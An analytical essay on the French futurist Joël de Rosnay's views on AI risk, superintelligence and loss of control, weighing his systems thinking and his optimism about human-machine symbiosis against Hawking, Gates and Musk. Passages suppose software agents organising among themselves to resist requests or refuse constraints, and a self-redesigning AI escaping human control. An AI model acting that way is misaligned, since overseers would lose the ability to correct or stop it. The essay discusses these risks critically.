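# Joël de Rosnay on AI risk, superintelligence and loss of control

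## Joël de Rosnay and the systems thinking behind his view of AI

Joël de Rosnay (born in Mauritius in 1937) is a French scientist, futurist and popular science writer who has argued for decades that people and their machines are growing into a single system. He rejects the prediction that artificial intelligence will dominate humanity. He expects the two to develop together, and he worries more about the large digital companies that hold everyone's data. Most of his statements about AI date from 2006 to 2017, before ChatGPT, but his reasoning goes back to a book on systems that he published in 1975 and to his 1995 proposal that human society, with its machines and networks, is turning into a living organism.

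Readers need some terms from the wider debate to follow de Rosnay. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The singularity, an idea that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised, is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes unpredictable. Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to extend the abilities and lifespans of individuals. De Rosnay dislikes it and calls his alternative hyperhumanism.

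### Career and kind of evidence

De Rosnay holds a French doctorate in science. According to *Joël de Rosnay Resume*, on his website Crossroads to the Future, he was a research associate in biology and computer graphics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then scientific attaché at the French embassy in the United States. He was scientific director of a venture capital group from 1971 to 1975, and directed research applications at the Institut Pasteur, the Paris institute for biological research, from 1975 to 1985. He later ran forecasting at the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, a science museum in Paris, until June 2002, and stayed on as adviser to its president. He also heads Biotics International, a firm he founded in 1992 to advise industry on new technologies.

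Accounts of his years at MIT differ. The profile box beside Sylvie Logean's 2017 interview in the Swiss newspaper Le Temps, *L'avenir de l'humanité réside dans l'intelligence collective augmentée*, lists him as a professor and researcher there from 1969 to 1975. Those dates are hard to reconcile with a venture capital post from 1971, and his own CV gives his rank only as research associate. The CV is probably more reliable, though it gives no dates for MIT. Public biographies record no death, so he would be 89 at the end of 2026. The CV's latest dated entries are from 2018, so it doesn't show that he still works.

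De Rosnay has set out his views on AI in essays, press interviews and talks. His publication lists cover the origins of life, personal computers, diet and epigenetics, but include no technical work on AI safety. His statements are therefore good evidence of what he believes and why, but much weaker evidence of how AI systems behave. He was himself wary of generalists. In *The Macroscope* (1979), the English edition of his 1975 book, he wrote that one should be careful of them because "they often remain in the realm of ideas". He preferred specialists who had learned to look beyond their field, and hoped to write as one.

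### The macroscope

*Le Macroscope* takes its title from an imaginary instrument. The microscope let people see the very small and the telescope the very large, and de Rosnay wanted a third tool for things that are too big, slow and complex to see, such as an economy or an ecosystem. In practice, the macroscope is a collection of methods from several disciplines, which he calls the systemic approach. *What is Cybernetics?* (2024), from the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, still uses the macroscope to introduce the subject.

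In the book's second chapter, *The Systemic Revolution*, de Rosnay describes the origins of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in living things and machines. In 1940 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on aiming devices for anti-aircraft guns, which predicted an aircraft's path from its past positions. When the engineers tried to reduce friction in the devices, the mechanism went into uncontrollable oscillations. Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happens in people. It happens in patients with certain injuries to the cerebellum, who cannot bring a glass of water to their mouth because each movement overshoots more than the last until the water spills. Wiener concluded that the gun and the arm both rely on a closed loop, in which information about the result of an action is used to correct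 the next one. The story explains a good deal about how de Rosnay thinks, because he has continued to compare organisms and machines in this way since writing the book.

In de Rosnay's fullest definition, a system is a collection of parts that keep acting on one another and whose organisation serves some goal. Nobody has to have intended that goal. A cell's goal, for example, is to maintain itself and replicate. Analysis, the usual scientific method, involves taking a system apart and changing one variable at a time. De Rosnay grants that this works when the parts are alike and affect one another weakly, like the molecules of a gas. In a cell or a national economy, the parts are varied and interact strongly, so new properties emerge and nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole by adding up the parts. A protein can recognise other molecules only because its chain of amino acids folds,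 and the same amino acids could not do so separately. To study such systems, investigators have to follow the interactions themselves and vary many things together, usually in a computer simulation. He regards the two methods as complementary.

One of de Rosnay's examples is a bank account. The balance is a reservoir, wages flow in, expenses flow out, and the holder's decisions are the valves. When the two flows match, the balance stays level even though the money in it keeps turning over. If the account falls into debt, interest adds to the outflow, which deepens the debt and raises the interest further. This is positive feedback, in which the result of a change pushes further in the same direction. With illustrative figures added to de Rosnay's example, a debt of 1,000 at 10 percent interest becomes 1,100 after one year and 1,210 after two, and doubles in a little over seven years.

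Negative feedback works in the opposite direction. The holder checks the balance and spends less as the debt grows. If each year's saving equals 30 percent of what the holder owed at the start of that year, the debt shrinks from 1,000 to 800 and then to 640. If it equals only 5 percent, there is still a correcting loop, but the debt grows because the interest exceeds the saving. De Rosnay's general rule is that a positive loop "left to itself can lead only to the destruction of the system", so any lasting system must contain negative loops strong enough to limit the positive ones. Delays also matter, because a correction based on old information may arrive after the problem has changed.

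The chapter also discusses the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby proposed in 1956. In de Rosnay's paraphrase, regulation works only when the controls are as complex as the system they regulate. He did not apply the law to AI, but it bears fairly directly on loss of control, because a human overseer may well have fewer responses available than a far more capable machine has ways to go wrong. De Rosnay applied it to ecology and management, and drew from it the rules that variety should be preserved and that imbalances should be corrected where they start instead of from a single centre. His later ideas about citizens and digital monopolies draw partly on this preference for local correction.

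De Rosnay wrote candidly that systemic models help people decide and act but are not rigorous enough to be a foundation for knowledge. Simulation reveals tendencies, but for societies it is "not directly predictive" because nobody can quantify fear or desire. He also mistrusted theories that claim to explain everything. These limits are sensible, and they also apply to his own forecasts about AI.

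The approach was not wholly de Rosnay's own. A Kirkus Reviews critic disputed the claim to newness in the English subtitle of *The Macroscope*, *A New World Scientific System*, and traced the book to the Group of Ten, a French discussion circle, and to the debate on limits to growth around the Club of Rome. De Rosnay had thanked the Group of Ten in his acknowledgements, and his chapter prominently features the MIT work behind the Club of Rome's report.

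### Biotique, the marriage of biology and computing

*The Macroscope* describes the computer as indispensable, but "only a catalyst, nothing more than a much-needed tool". Within a few years de Rosnay was writing about a much closer connection between computing and biology. He told Logean that he had been talking since 1982 about *biotique* ("biotics" in English), his word for combining the two.

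The early papers deal mostly with very small components. Biotics' *Bibliographie sur la biotique* includes titles from the mid-1980s on molecular machine engineering, bioelectronics and molecular electronic devices. By 2001, de Rosnay had widened the idea to include nanotechnology. The abstract of a paper from that year, reproduced in Crossroads to the Future's *Articles*, describes molecular, computational and mechanical research as increasingly interdependent.

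In the 2017 interview, de Rosnay extended biotique to the brain. Logean had brought up Neuralink, the company Elon Musk had just announced to develop brain implants, and de Rosnay replied that the news did not surprise him. He expected that probes and processors could soon be placed in neurons, and that with AI's help people would carry out complex tasks learned in an instant, as if they had downloaded an app. Electrodes that record from or stimulate neurons are an established technology, but instant learning is not, and he offered no mechanism for it. The early titles support his claim to have foreseen a convergence of biology and electronics, but they lend little support to the idea of instant learning.

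### The cybiont

*L'Homme symbiotique* (1995), published in English as *The Symbiotic Man* (2000), extends the merging of biology and machines to the whole of society. De Rosnay called the resulting organism the cybiont, from "cybernetics" and "biology". In an interview with the researcher Federico Casalegno, *Une vision du futur* (1998), he described it as a hypothetical model and a useful metaphor, but also said that it already existed in a primitive state. The two descriptions are in tension, and he never quite chose between them. He thought it mattered little when the cybiont would mature, and suggested the first or second half of the coming millennium.

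In *Homo symbioticus*, a review of the German edition, Richard Resch (1999) lists the parts of the organism de Rosnay describes. People are its cells. Markets, factories, power stations, roads and communication networks are its organs, nerves and metabolism, and it feeds on carbohydrates, fossil fuels and electricity. The Internet is the embryo of its brain. The organism can also fall ill, with global warming as its fever and the hole in the ozone layer as its skin cancer. De Rosnay blamed these illnesses on an economics that rewards individuals for using up shared resources.

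The physical traffic of energy, goods and messages holds the cybiont together by making each part depend on others. Feedback also holds it together, and de Rosnay discussed this with Casalegno in political terms. Elections, opinion polls and televised demonstrations all carry information from the public to decision-makers, and he expected electronic networks to carry far more of it. But he did not want leaders to put questions to the public and act at once on the answers, because policy would then swing with passing enthusiasms, much as the gun swung in Wiener's workshop. Elected representatives and other intermediaries slow the signal and damp the swings. So in 1998 he already thought the cybiont needed some delay in its feedback, a more cautious position than general enthusiasm for connected brains.

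De Rosnay's comparison of people to cells began in *The Macroscope* as a way to show a cell looking up at the organism that shelters it, rather than a biologist looking down at the cell. People likewise live inside economies and cities that none of them can see whole. In his interview with Casalegno, he added that people are building the cybiont from within, chaotically and with no overall plan, as enzymes might work inside a first primitive cell. He thought the comparison would make people feel responsible, because it puts individual action at the centre of the world's evolution. But in the same interview he calls people enzymes, cells and "neurons of the Earth", the last an image he had already used in *Le cerveau planétaire* (1986). An enzyme is a molecule and a neuron is a living cell, so what follows from one comparison need not follow from the others.

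De Rosnay also expected the cybiont's networks to contain "intelligent agents", programs that would sort their owner's mail, arrange meetings with other agents, compare prices and manage investments. Agents based on language models now do much of this. He expected his agents to improve by mutation and selection, through genetic algorithms, whereas developers have mostly built today's agents by training large neural networks. Though better known for telling people not to be afraid, he also described dangers, including a small-scale loss of control. Someone might hijack an agent that knew its owner's secrets and turn it against that person, and agents in a difficult negotiation might organise among themselves to resist requests or refuse constraints.

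In an article on AI, de Rosnay (2015) again used the idea of an organism, writing that connected objects working closely with people already form "a planetary macro-organism" that processes information in its own way. His case for living alongside AI relies heavily on this idea, so its scientific standing is worth checking.

### The global brain

The cybiont belongs to a line of research on the "global brain". Francis Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, defines this as a metaphor for the collectively intelligent network that people form with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, places de Rosnay among the writers who treat society as an organism, a tradition that includes the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer and has roots in Aristotle. Others, like H. G. Wells, came to the idea from the dream of a universal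 encyclopaedia, and still others, like the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, from a belief in an emerging higher consciousness. According to the P2P Foundation's *Global Brain*, de Rosnay and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress were perhaps the first to connect the idea with the emerging Internet.

Heylighen's criticism carries some weight because he is a sympathetic reader who helped put *The Macroscope* online. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) groups de Rosnay's books with several others that revive the comparison between society and an organism. He finds that they are mostly metaphorical, pointing out likenesses without analysing the mechanisms that would make society behave like a living thing. The paper tries to supply such mechanisms.

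Resch objected that *L'Homme symbiotique* gives selfish people no real reason to change, since they gain most when everyone else cooperates. De Rosnay relied on growing knowledge and interdependence to bring about a "new humanism", and Resch considered this reliance a form of biological determinism. If the change were so natural, Resch added, de Rosnay would not also need to call for regulation and education.

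This seems right, and biology supports it. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and seldom do well at the body's expense, except in cancer, whereas people and companies often prosper at the expense of their society. Even Heylighen, who thinks global society is becoming a superorganism, compares it for now to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive on their own as well as together.

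## Why he does not expect AI to dominate humanity

De Rosnay made his main case against the fear of AI in a column for the French magazine L'Obs on 26 April 2015. He drew it from lectures on the "utopia of transhumanism" that he had given on 3 February at the Grand Orient de France, a Masonic organisation. De Rosnay (2015) disagreed with three of the famous people who had warned about AI in the preceding months: the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. He thought that the fear of AI followed the pattern of an old myth, that AI was still far too weak to threaten anyone, and that the warnings repeated a mistake the economist Thomas Malthus had made about food and population.

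### What Hawking, Gates and Musk had said

In de Rosnay's summary, Hawking expected machines more intelligent than people to end up enslaving humanity. But in the warning reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* in December 2014, Hawking expected machines to supersede people and did not mention slavery. The BBC had asked him about an update to his speech system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that such early forms had proved very useful, but that full AI could end the human race. He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, and that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow.

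Gates's position, which de Rosnay described as alarmist language about AI dominating humanity, was fairly mild. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, a Reddit user asked him in January 2015 how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", but thought machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He expected the concern to come a few decades later. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) noted that a week earlier he had told an interviewer he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

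Musk used stronger language, telling an audience at MIT on 24 October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He leaned towards national and international regulation. De Rosnay wrote that Musk was paying the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, to find ways to control AI and even stop it. The institute's announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), gave the aim as keeping AI beneficial to humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money was for technical AI research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. Neither announcement mentions stopping AI.

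So de Rosnay was arguing against a harsher position than any of the three had taken in these statements. The BBC had also interviewed an optimist, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and was betting that AI would be a force for good. De Rosnay was more confident than Carpenter, who expected full AI within a few decades and admitted that nobody can know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

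### Frankenstein and the apocalypse

De Rosnay traced the fear of AI to the story of Frankenstein, whose creature turns against its maker. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" made the fear worse, because people regard intelligence as natural and reject an artificial kind. He noted that the Japanese see robots as essential assistants. He also found religious echoes of the apocalypse and the last judgement in the way people talk about AI, and a hint of "divinity" in Kurzweil's singularity. Two years later he told Logean that people had feared being overtaken by machines since the loom, and again with the train, the aeroplane and the computer. He called the fear quite normal, but thought it kept people from seeing how such inventions could benefit humanity.

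This has some merit. In the same MIT remarks, quoted at length in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, Musk said "we're summoning the demon" and described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control it. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened Hawking's scenario to a series of science-fiction films.

But the origin of a fear does not determine whether it is justified. Hawking argued that a machine that redesigns itself could improve faster than people can respond. That argument may be wrong, but the fact that Mary Shelley wrote a novel about something similar does not refute it. The comparison with the loom does not refute it either, since no loom could design a better loom. Some of those earlier fears also came true, as hand-loom weavers did lose their living. De Rosnay took the threat to people's work more seriously than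 the threat of domination. He asked in the column what would remain for people if AI could rival doctors, lawyers and teachers.

His own alternative also has religious overtones. He ended the column by promising "a kind of virtual immortality" to people who join a collective intelligence, and by describing a universe heading towards a "Point Omega", a phrase from the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin. Any objection to the singularity for its hint of divinity should apply to the Omega Point too.

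De Rosnay did fear that some people would dominate others. He warned that if only the rich could afford to enhance their bodies and brains, a superhuman caste might come to rule everyone else.

### AI as still undeveloped

De Rosnay reassured readers that AI was "still undeveloped". He wrote that the world was far from having algorithms that could feel, use intuition, make enlightened decisions and command the physical means to threaten humankind. This was a reasonable description in 2015, but it did not contradict Gates, who had placed the danger decades away. De Rosnay also did not think these limits were permanent, because earlier in the same column he found it easy to imagine robots that would someday be empathetic, intuitive and capable of abstract thought.

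About two years later, de Rosnay was still stressing the limits of machines in a joint interview with Hervé Adam, general manager of the engineering firm VINCI Energies France, for the online magazine The Agility Effect. The interview is undated, but its reference to the French presidential campaign suggests 2017. De Rosnay said he had become critical of calling objects "smart". In his view, people are the intelligent ones because their intelligence is made of emotions, complex values and symbols that machines cannot fully grasp.

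As of late 2026, the 2015 description is badly out of date. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still dispute whether these systems feel anything, but Hawking's scenario does not depend on it, because a system that is good at redesigning itself could become uncontrollable without emotions.

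AI would not need a robot body, since software can act through whatever people connect it to. De Rosnay wrote in his own column that people had already handed jobs such as trading shares and controlling motorway traffic to the cybiont, his term for a planetary organism of humans and machines, because their own brains could not handle them in real time. So by his own account, automated systems already had some of the physical means that he said AI lacked.

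De Rosnay also supported his reassurance by claiming that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, does not apply to AI. Yet in the same column he called progress in computers, neural networks and robots exponential, and in the interview with Adam he said that Gates and Hawking were right about this. Moore's law also describes exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period.

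The two statements are compatible if he meant that hardware improves exponentially and algorithms do not. The French technology writer Olivier Ezratty held roughly this view in 2016. On his site Opinions Libres, he wrote that a Moore's law for algorithms and software was hard to assess because nobody measured it, though they accounted for much of digital progress. He thought the principles behind neural networks were advancing slowly, while better hardware was making the networks far more usable. But if so, AI can benefit from growing computing power even when its algorithms don't improve. Ezratty was also wary of the word "exponential". In *La dérive des exponentielles 1/3*, on the same site, he observed that futurists often rely on it to justify their prophecies, and gave Kurzweil as an example.

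De Rosnay's reassurances about AI depend on it improving slowly, but his predictions about the future of the human brain depend on it improving fast. If AI does not improve exponentially, the danger Hawking warned of is less likely, but so is the exponential growth that de Rosnay expected people to share in.

### The Malthus argument

De Rosnay accused those who warn about AI of making the same mistake as Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply because population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) and food production only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4). In de Rosnay's account, the warnings compare machines that improve exponentially with a brain that changes only by slow, linear mutation. This is a fair reading of Hawking, who contrasted self-improving machines with slow biological evolution, but Gates made no such comparison in his Reddit answer,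 and Musk made none at MIT.

In the interview with Adam, de Rosnay repeated the argument, this time naming Gates and Hawking. He said they were right that AI is developing exponentially but wrong to see the brain's development as linear, because a brain connected to AI and to digital networks, "first in tandem then in symbiosis", also evolves exponentially. Malthus was wrong partly because food production itself grew much faster than he had assumed, which anyone could check by measuring the harvest. De Rosnay does not show that human ability grows by itself, because he credits the person with the combined abilities of person and machine.

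Suppose that human ability stays at 1, while machine ability starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The two might add up, as when a person and a machine work on separate tasks, or they might multiply, as when neither can produce anything without the other.

| Years | Human | Machine | Sum | Human share of the sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
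| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1/5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1/9 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 1/17 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 33 | 1/33 | 32 |

If the pair's abilities add together, the total reaches 33 after ten years and nearly doubles every two years, so de Rosnay could truthfully call the pair's growth nearly exponential. But the human has contributed nothing to that growth. The human share has fallen from a half to 1/33, so removing the person would lower the total only from 33 to 32.

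If the abilities multiply, the pair reaches 32 and the human remains indispensable, because a human factor of zero would make the product zero. Improving the person also helps far more, since doubling human ability in the tenth year would raise the product from 32 to 64, but the sum only from 33 to 34. De Rosnay's optimism makes much more sense if the abilities multiply. Which case is closer to reality depends on the task and on what the machine can do alone, and experiments on people working with AI are needed to find out.

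De Rosnay might answer that human ability will not stay at 1, but to keep its share at a half, it would have to double every two years, as machine ability does. Slower exponential growth would not be enough. If human ability grew by 10 percent a year, it would reach about 2.6 after ten years and make up only about 7.5 percent of the sum. The evidence he offered was the smartphone, whose GPS and camera he said give people a sense of being everywhere at once. That gain is real, but it comes from the machine, and people lose it when the battery dies.

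Adam supported de Rosnay by comparing AI to farm machinery. Adam said that people a century ago might have seen mechanisation as a threat, but machines took over the tedious work, people kept developing their skills, and the planet now feeds far more people. But tractors also replaced farm horses, which were left without other work. The comparison is reassuring only if people will use AI as farmers used tractors, rather than be replaced by it as the horses were, which is disputed.

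Neither calculation measures who is in control. A person who contributes 1/33 of the ability in the additive case might still hold the off switch, while a person in the multiplicative case might be indispensable and have no say, like the enslaved people on whom slave owners depended. Control depends on who sets the goals and whether people can notice and correct a mistake in time. A wide gap in ability probably makes noticing and correcting mistakes harder, as Ashby's law of requisite variety implies.

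This gap in the argument affects his plainest denial: "No, artificial intelligence will not make people the slaves of machines." It appears in *What will humanity be like tomorrow?*, the notice for a lecture at the Flagey arts centre in Brussels. He expects instead a shared, enhanced intelligence that will free the brain from individualism and competition. The notice is undated, but its wording is so close to what he told Logean that it probably dates from around 2017. Even if this shared intelligence came about, it would show at most that machines still needed people. That would partly answer Hawking's fear that machines would supersede humanity, but it would not rule out servitude.

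### The condition of worldwide control

According to the introduction to the L'Obs column, AI will open new dimensions of the human brain as long as people can ensure "worldwide control" of it. That phrase may well be an editor's, since the introduction refers to de Rosnay in the third person. The statement in Le Temps that AI could make people more human if well controlled likewise comes from the newspaper's introduction to Logean's interview. In the body of the L'Obs column, de Rosnay sets a softer condition, writing that the good outcome will follow only if people can ensure "a synergetic relationship" between AI and interconnected human brains.

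He wrote little about how to ensure it. In the column, he joked that people should fear artificial intelligence less than natural stupidity, and concluded that humans need education and that robots need "educating" at the same time. He did not explain what educating a robot would involve. Developers now train AI systems to follow written principles, which is fairly close to what he may have had in mind, but their methods are still imperfect. He told Logean that people must find ways to live in symbiosis with robots, "this new species that we have created", and not against them. He again relied on education and the spread of knowledge to achieve this.

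In the interview with Adam he came closer to describing a legal mechanism when he mentioned a European proposal to make robots "electronic persons" with rights and obligations, which he thought might lead to a tax on robots. But he was discussing how to pay for social protection, and taxing robots would not necessarily enable people to switch them off. The European Union did not adopt the idea, and its AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies and organisations that develop or use AI, not on the machines. De Rosnay also hoped that connected citizens would act as a counterweight to the large digital companies, rather than to AI itself.

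This falls short of his own rule in *The Macroscope*, that negative feedback must limit positive feedback. An AI that redesigns itself, and so gets better at redesigning itself, is a clear case of positive feedback. Hawking's warning can therefore be restated in de Rosnay's terms, and a full reply would have to identify the negative feedback that would limit this process. One candidate is a requirement that developers halt training when a model fails a safety test. It would work only if the test caught the problem early enough, since de Rosnay had also stressed the danger of late corrections. He proposed no such limit in the column or in these interviews.

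Nobody has worldwide control of AI in December 2026. The binding rules cover single countries, states or blocs. The European AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but only if they offer those models in the European Union. The leading companies also publish their own safety policies, under which they test new models and may delay or withhold them. These commitments are largely voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. No international agreement limits how capable an AI system may become. If the phrase in the introduction does represent de Rosnay's view, the condition for his optimism has not been met.

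### The French debate since 2022

De Rosnay may have changed his mind, but searches find no statement by him on the dangers or control of AI since 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The newest item on his list of articles in English is the L'Obs column. He returned to the subject in French with a journal article, *Transhumanisme ou hyperhumanisme ?* (2018), but that also predates the current systems. His 2015 judgement that AI was "still undeveloped" therefore can't be taken as his opinion of AI today. It was also a short-range judgement, and he told the interviewer from The Agility Effect that futurists find it easier to grasp 50-year trends than to see three years ahead.

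The French computer scientist Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University, dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing by large technology companies in a November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry e-Magazine, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*. De Rosnay also distrusts the prediction, but he blamed it on myth and religion. Devillers's suspicion is reasonable, since these companies gain when investors believe in superintelligence. But a company can profit from a prediction that turns out to be true, and AI has advanced a great deal since she spoke.

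Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, holds nearly the opposite view. He expects AI to surpass almost every human in intelligence in 2027, and superintelligence to arrive during the next French president's term. Like de Rosnay, he speaks of AI as a new species that people will have to coexist with. He thinks it might govern better than politicians, but considers it extremely dangerous to give it power. He would forbid AI to improve itself without human control or to make decisions without human permission. The first limit directly targets the runaway loop that Hawking described, and is more specific than de Rosnay's advice to educate the robots.

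## Complementarity and symbiosis between people and AI

De Rosnay's answer to the fear of domination is that people and AI will grow together. He explained this most clearly to Logean in Le Temps on 1 April 2017, describing two stages. In complementarity, which he thought had already begun, people and AI each supply what the other lacks. In symbiosis, which he expected to emerge over the following decades, they become so closely linked that they develop as one system.

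### From the smartphone to the brain implant

His example of complementarity was the generation then aged 18 to 25. He said that for them a smartphone is more a prosthesis that extends the body than a communication tool. A young founder can download apps and act as a start-up's accountant, promoter and marketing agent, doing "ten jobs in one". He had described a similar division of work in 1998, when he told Casalegno that software agents would take over a secretary's tedious routine and leave the tasks that need human contact. In both cases the person decides what the work is for and the software does much of it. Many people now use AI this way, but a start-up whose founder does ten jobs has fewer jobs to offer other people.

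Symbiosis starts when the connection moves closer to the body. De Rosnay thought phones already let people "click" on their surroundings, for instance by scanning QR codes. Later interfaces would sit on the skin, in clothing or in the head, and would let body and machine communicate directly. With processors in the neurons, people could reprogram parts of the brain from outside, or from inside, as he believed they do in self-hypnosis and meditation.

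Medical implants have since made some progress towards what de Rosnay predicted. Some paralysed people now move a cursor or produce synthetic speech through electrodes in the brain. But these devices mainly carry signals out of the brain, and the instant learning he predicted would require them to put knowledge into it.

In *Demain le symbionet* (Cler, 2011), a Québec Science interview, de Rosnay said the greatest risk of a "symbiotic Web" was information returning from the outside world to the brain. He said someone could alter how a person's brain works without that person noticing, for example by triggering hormones that cause a feeling of satisfaction during a contract negotiation or an interrogation. Six years later, in an interview with Logean, he presented outside access to the brain as a benefit and did not mention this risk. He did not explain in either interview how the owner of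 an implant could control who writes to it.

### Time for other people

For de Rosnay, becoming more human means having more time for others, generosity and solidarity. He expected AI to free this time by taking over routine work. He also expected symbiosis to open "compartments" of the brain that competition, selfishness and centralisation now inhibit.

AI can save people time, but they may not be free to give it away. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024. Those who used AI chatbots saved around 3 percent of their working hours and mostly spent the time on other work. Today's systems can do far more, so the savings have probably grown, but time an employee saves at work still belongs to the employer unless the two agree otherwise.

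The claim about the brain has much less support. De Rosnay named no brain region and no experiment, and "compartments" is best read as a figure of speech. When Cler asked de Rosnay whether he was too optimistic, he pointed to people on social networks who wanted to do something for their town or the planet, but conceded that "every man for himself" still came first. Resch had already argued that people discount distant gains and harms even when they understand them, which is why they smoke, waste energy and evade taxes. This is a reason to doubt that knowledge and connection would make people less self-interested.

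### Hyperhumanism against transhumanism

De Rosnay calls the result of symbiosis hyperhumanism. Transhumanists want to improve individuals, while he wants to integrate people into a collective that improves all of them. In his 2015 column, he called transhumanism elitist, egotistical and narcissistic.

It is elitist because only the rich could afford the changes to body and brain. This concern is serious, but it depends on prices. Mobile phones were once a luxury too, and he now treats the smartphone as a prosthesis for a whole generation. It is egotistical, he wrote, because everything that comes from nature must return to it, and evolution needs death as well as life. That argument is too broad, since it would count equally against antibiotics. It is narcissistic because the quest for immortality could set old and young competing for resources and power. This objection seems the strongest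 because it would hold even if the treatment were free.

In the same column, de Rosnay wrote that transhumanist advances deserve respect because, with critical reflection, they could prolong life, push back the limits of the body and help society develop. He objects to transhumanism's focus on individuals, which is not essential to the idea. The biologist Julian Huxley, whom de Rosnay credits with coining the term in 1957, hoped that humanity would transcend itself as a whole rather than one individual at a time, a view fairly close to hyperhumanism.

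De Rosnay used an argument from biology to answer a common fear that merging into something larger would make people less themselves. A blood cell or a liver cell, he wrote, is much more "itself" inside the body than in a laboratory dish of nutrients, because there it can use all the functions its genome makes possible. Likewise, he argued, people in symbiosis with one another and with machines would develop qualities that the struggle to survive now suppresses.

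The biological premise is partly true. Liver cells soon lose many of their specialised functions in an ordinary culture dish. But the red blood cell, which he also names, is a poor example. As it matures in the human body, it expels its nucleus and nearly all its DNA to make room for haemoglobin. It then carries oxygen for about four months before the body breaks it down.

Bodies discard cells all the time. In the embryo, cells between the fingers die so that the fingers can separate, and the immune system kills many of its own developing cells because they would attack the body. This is normal for an organism, which keeps cells for what they contribute, however well integrated they are. People have interests apart from any function they serve, so a society could be highly integrated and specialised and still treat some of its members very badly. De Rosnay would need a further principle to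 protect them, such as individual rights. The cell analogy does not provide one, but the humanism he appeals to in the column does, because it affirms the dignity and worth of every individual.

### Jobs and the robot tax

De Rosnay was less optimistic about work. In the column he wrote that its possible disappearance would affect more than income, because work creates social ties and gives many people's lives meaning. In the joint interview with Adam in The Agility Effect, he said that robotics would destroy jobs in some areas and create them in others, at least in building and maintaining robots and in the interfaces with them. He gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the new jobs would match the lost ones in number, pay or location. AI can now also do much of the programming that such work involves.

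De Rosnay thought a tax on robots was "an idea worth pursuing". In France, contributions from wages pay for much of workers' health cover and pensions, so replacing a worker with a robot also removes a contribution. De Rosnay reasoned that a tax on the robot could make up the loss. Adam was open to this but wanted the tax to be at least Europe-wide, because a country that taxed robots on its own would drive factories elsewhere. It is also hard to decide what to tax. Industrial robots are easy to count, but it is harder to say how many robots a language model should count as if it does a tenth of the work of a thousand clerks. A tax on company profits would avoid the counting, but it would lose the direct link to replaced workers that de Rosnay had in mind.

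### The augmented doctor

Medicine is de Rosnay's most detailed case of complementarity, and the one researchers have tested most thoroughly. When Logean asked whether doctors should fear for their profession, de Rosnay answered "absolutely not". He said that doctors who knew how to use AI for diagnostic suggestions and for help with the scientific literature would become "augmented doctors". AI would give them a complete view of a patient's file minutes before the consultation, leaving time for the human bond he considered essential to the job. He wanted medical training to be shorter, with less memorising and more practice in finding and connecting information.

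AI working alone has since become very good at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in Science on 22 October. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The results show that AI has a great deal to offer doctors, but the study compared the system with doctors working without it, so it did not measure how much a doctor would add to the AI. Simulated cases also leave out the physical examination and the patient's fear.

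Earlier experiments on teams of people and AI were discouraging. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from several fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was.

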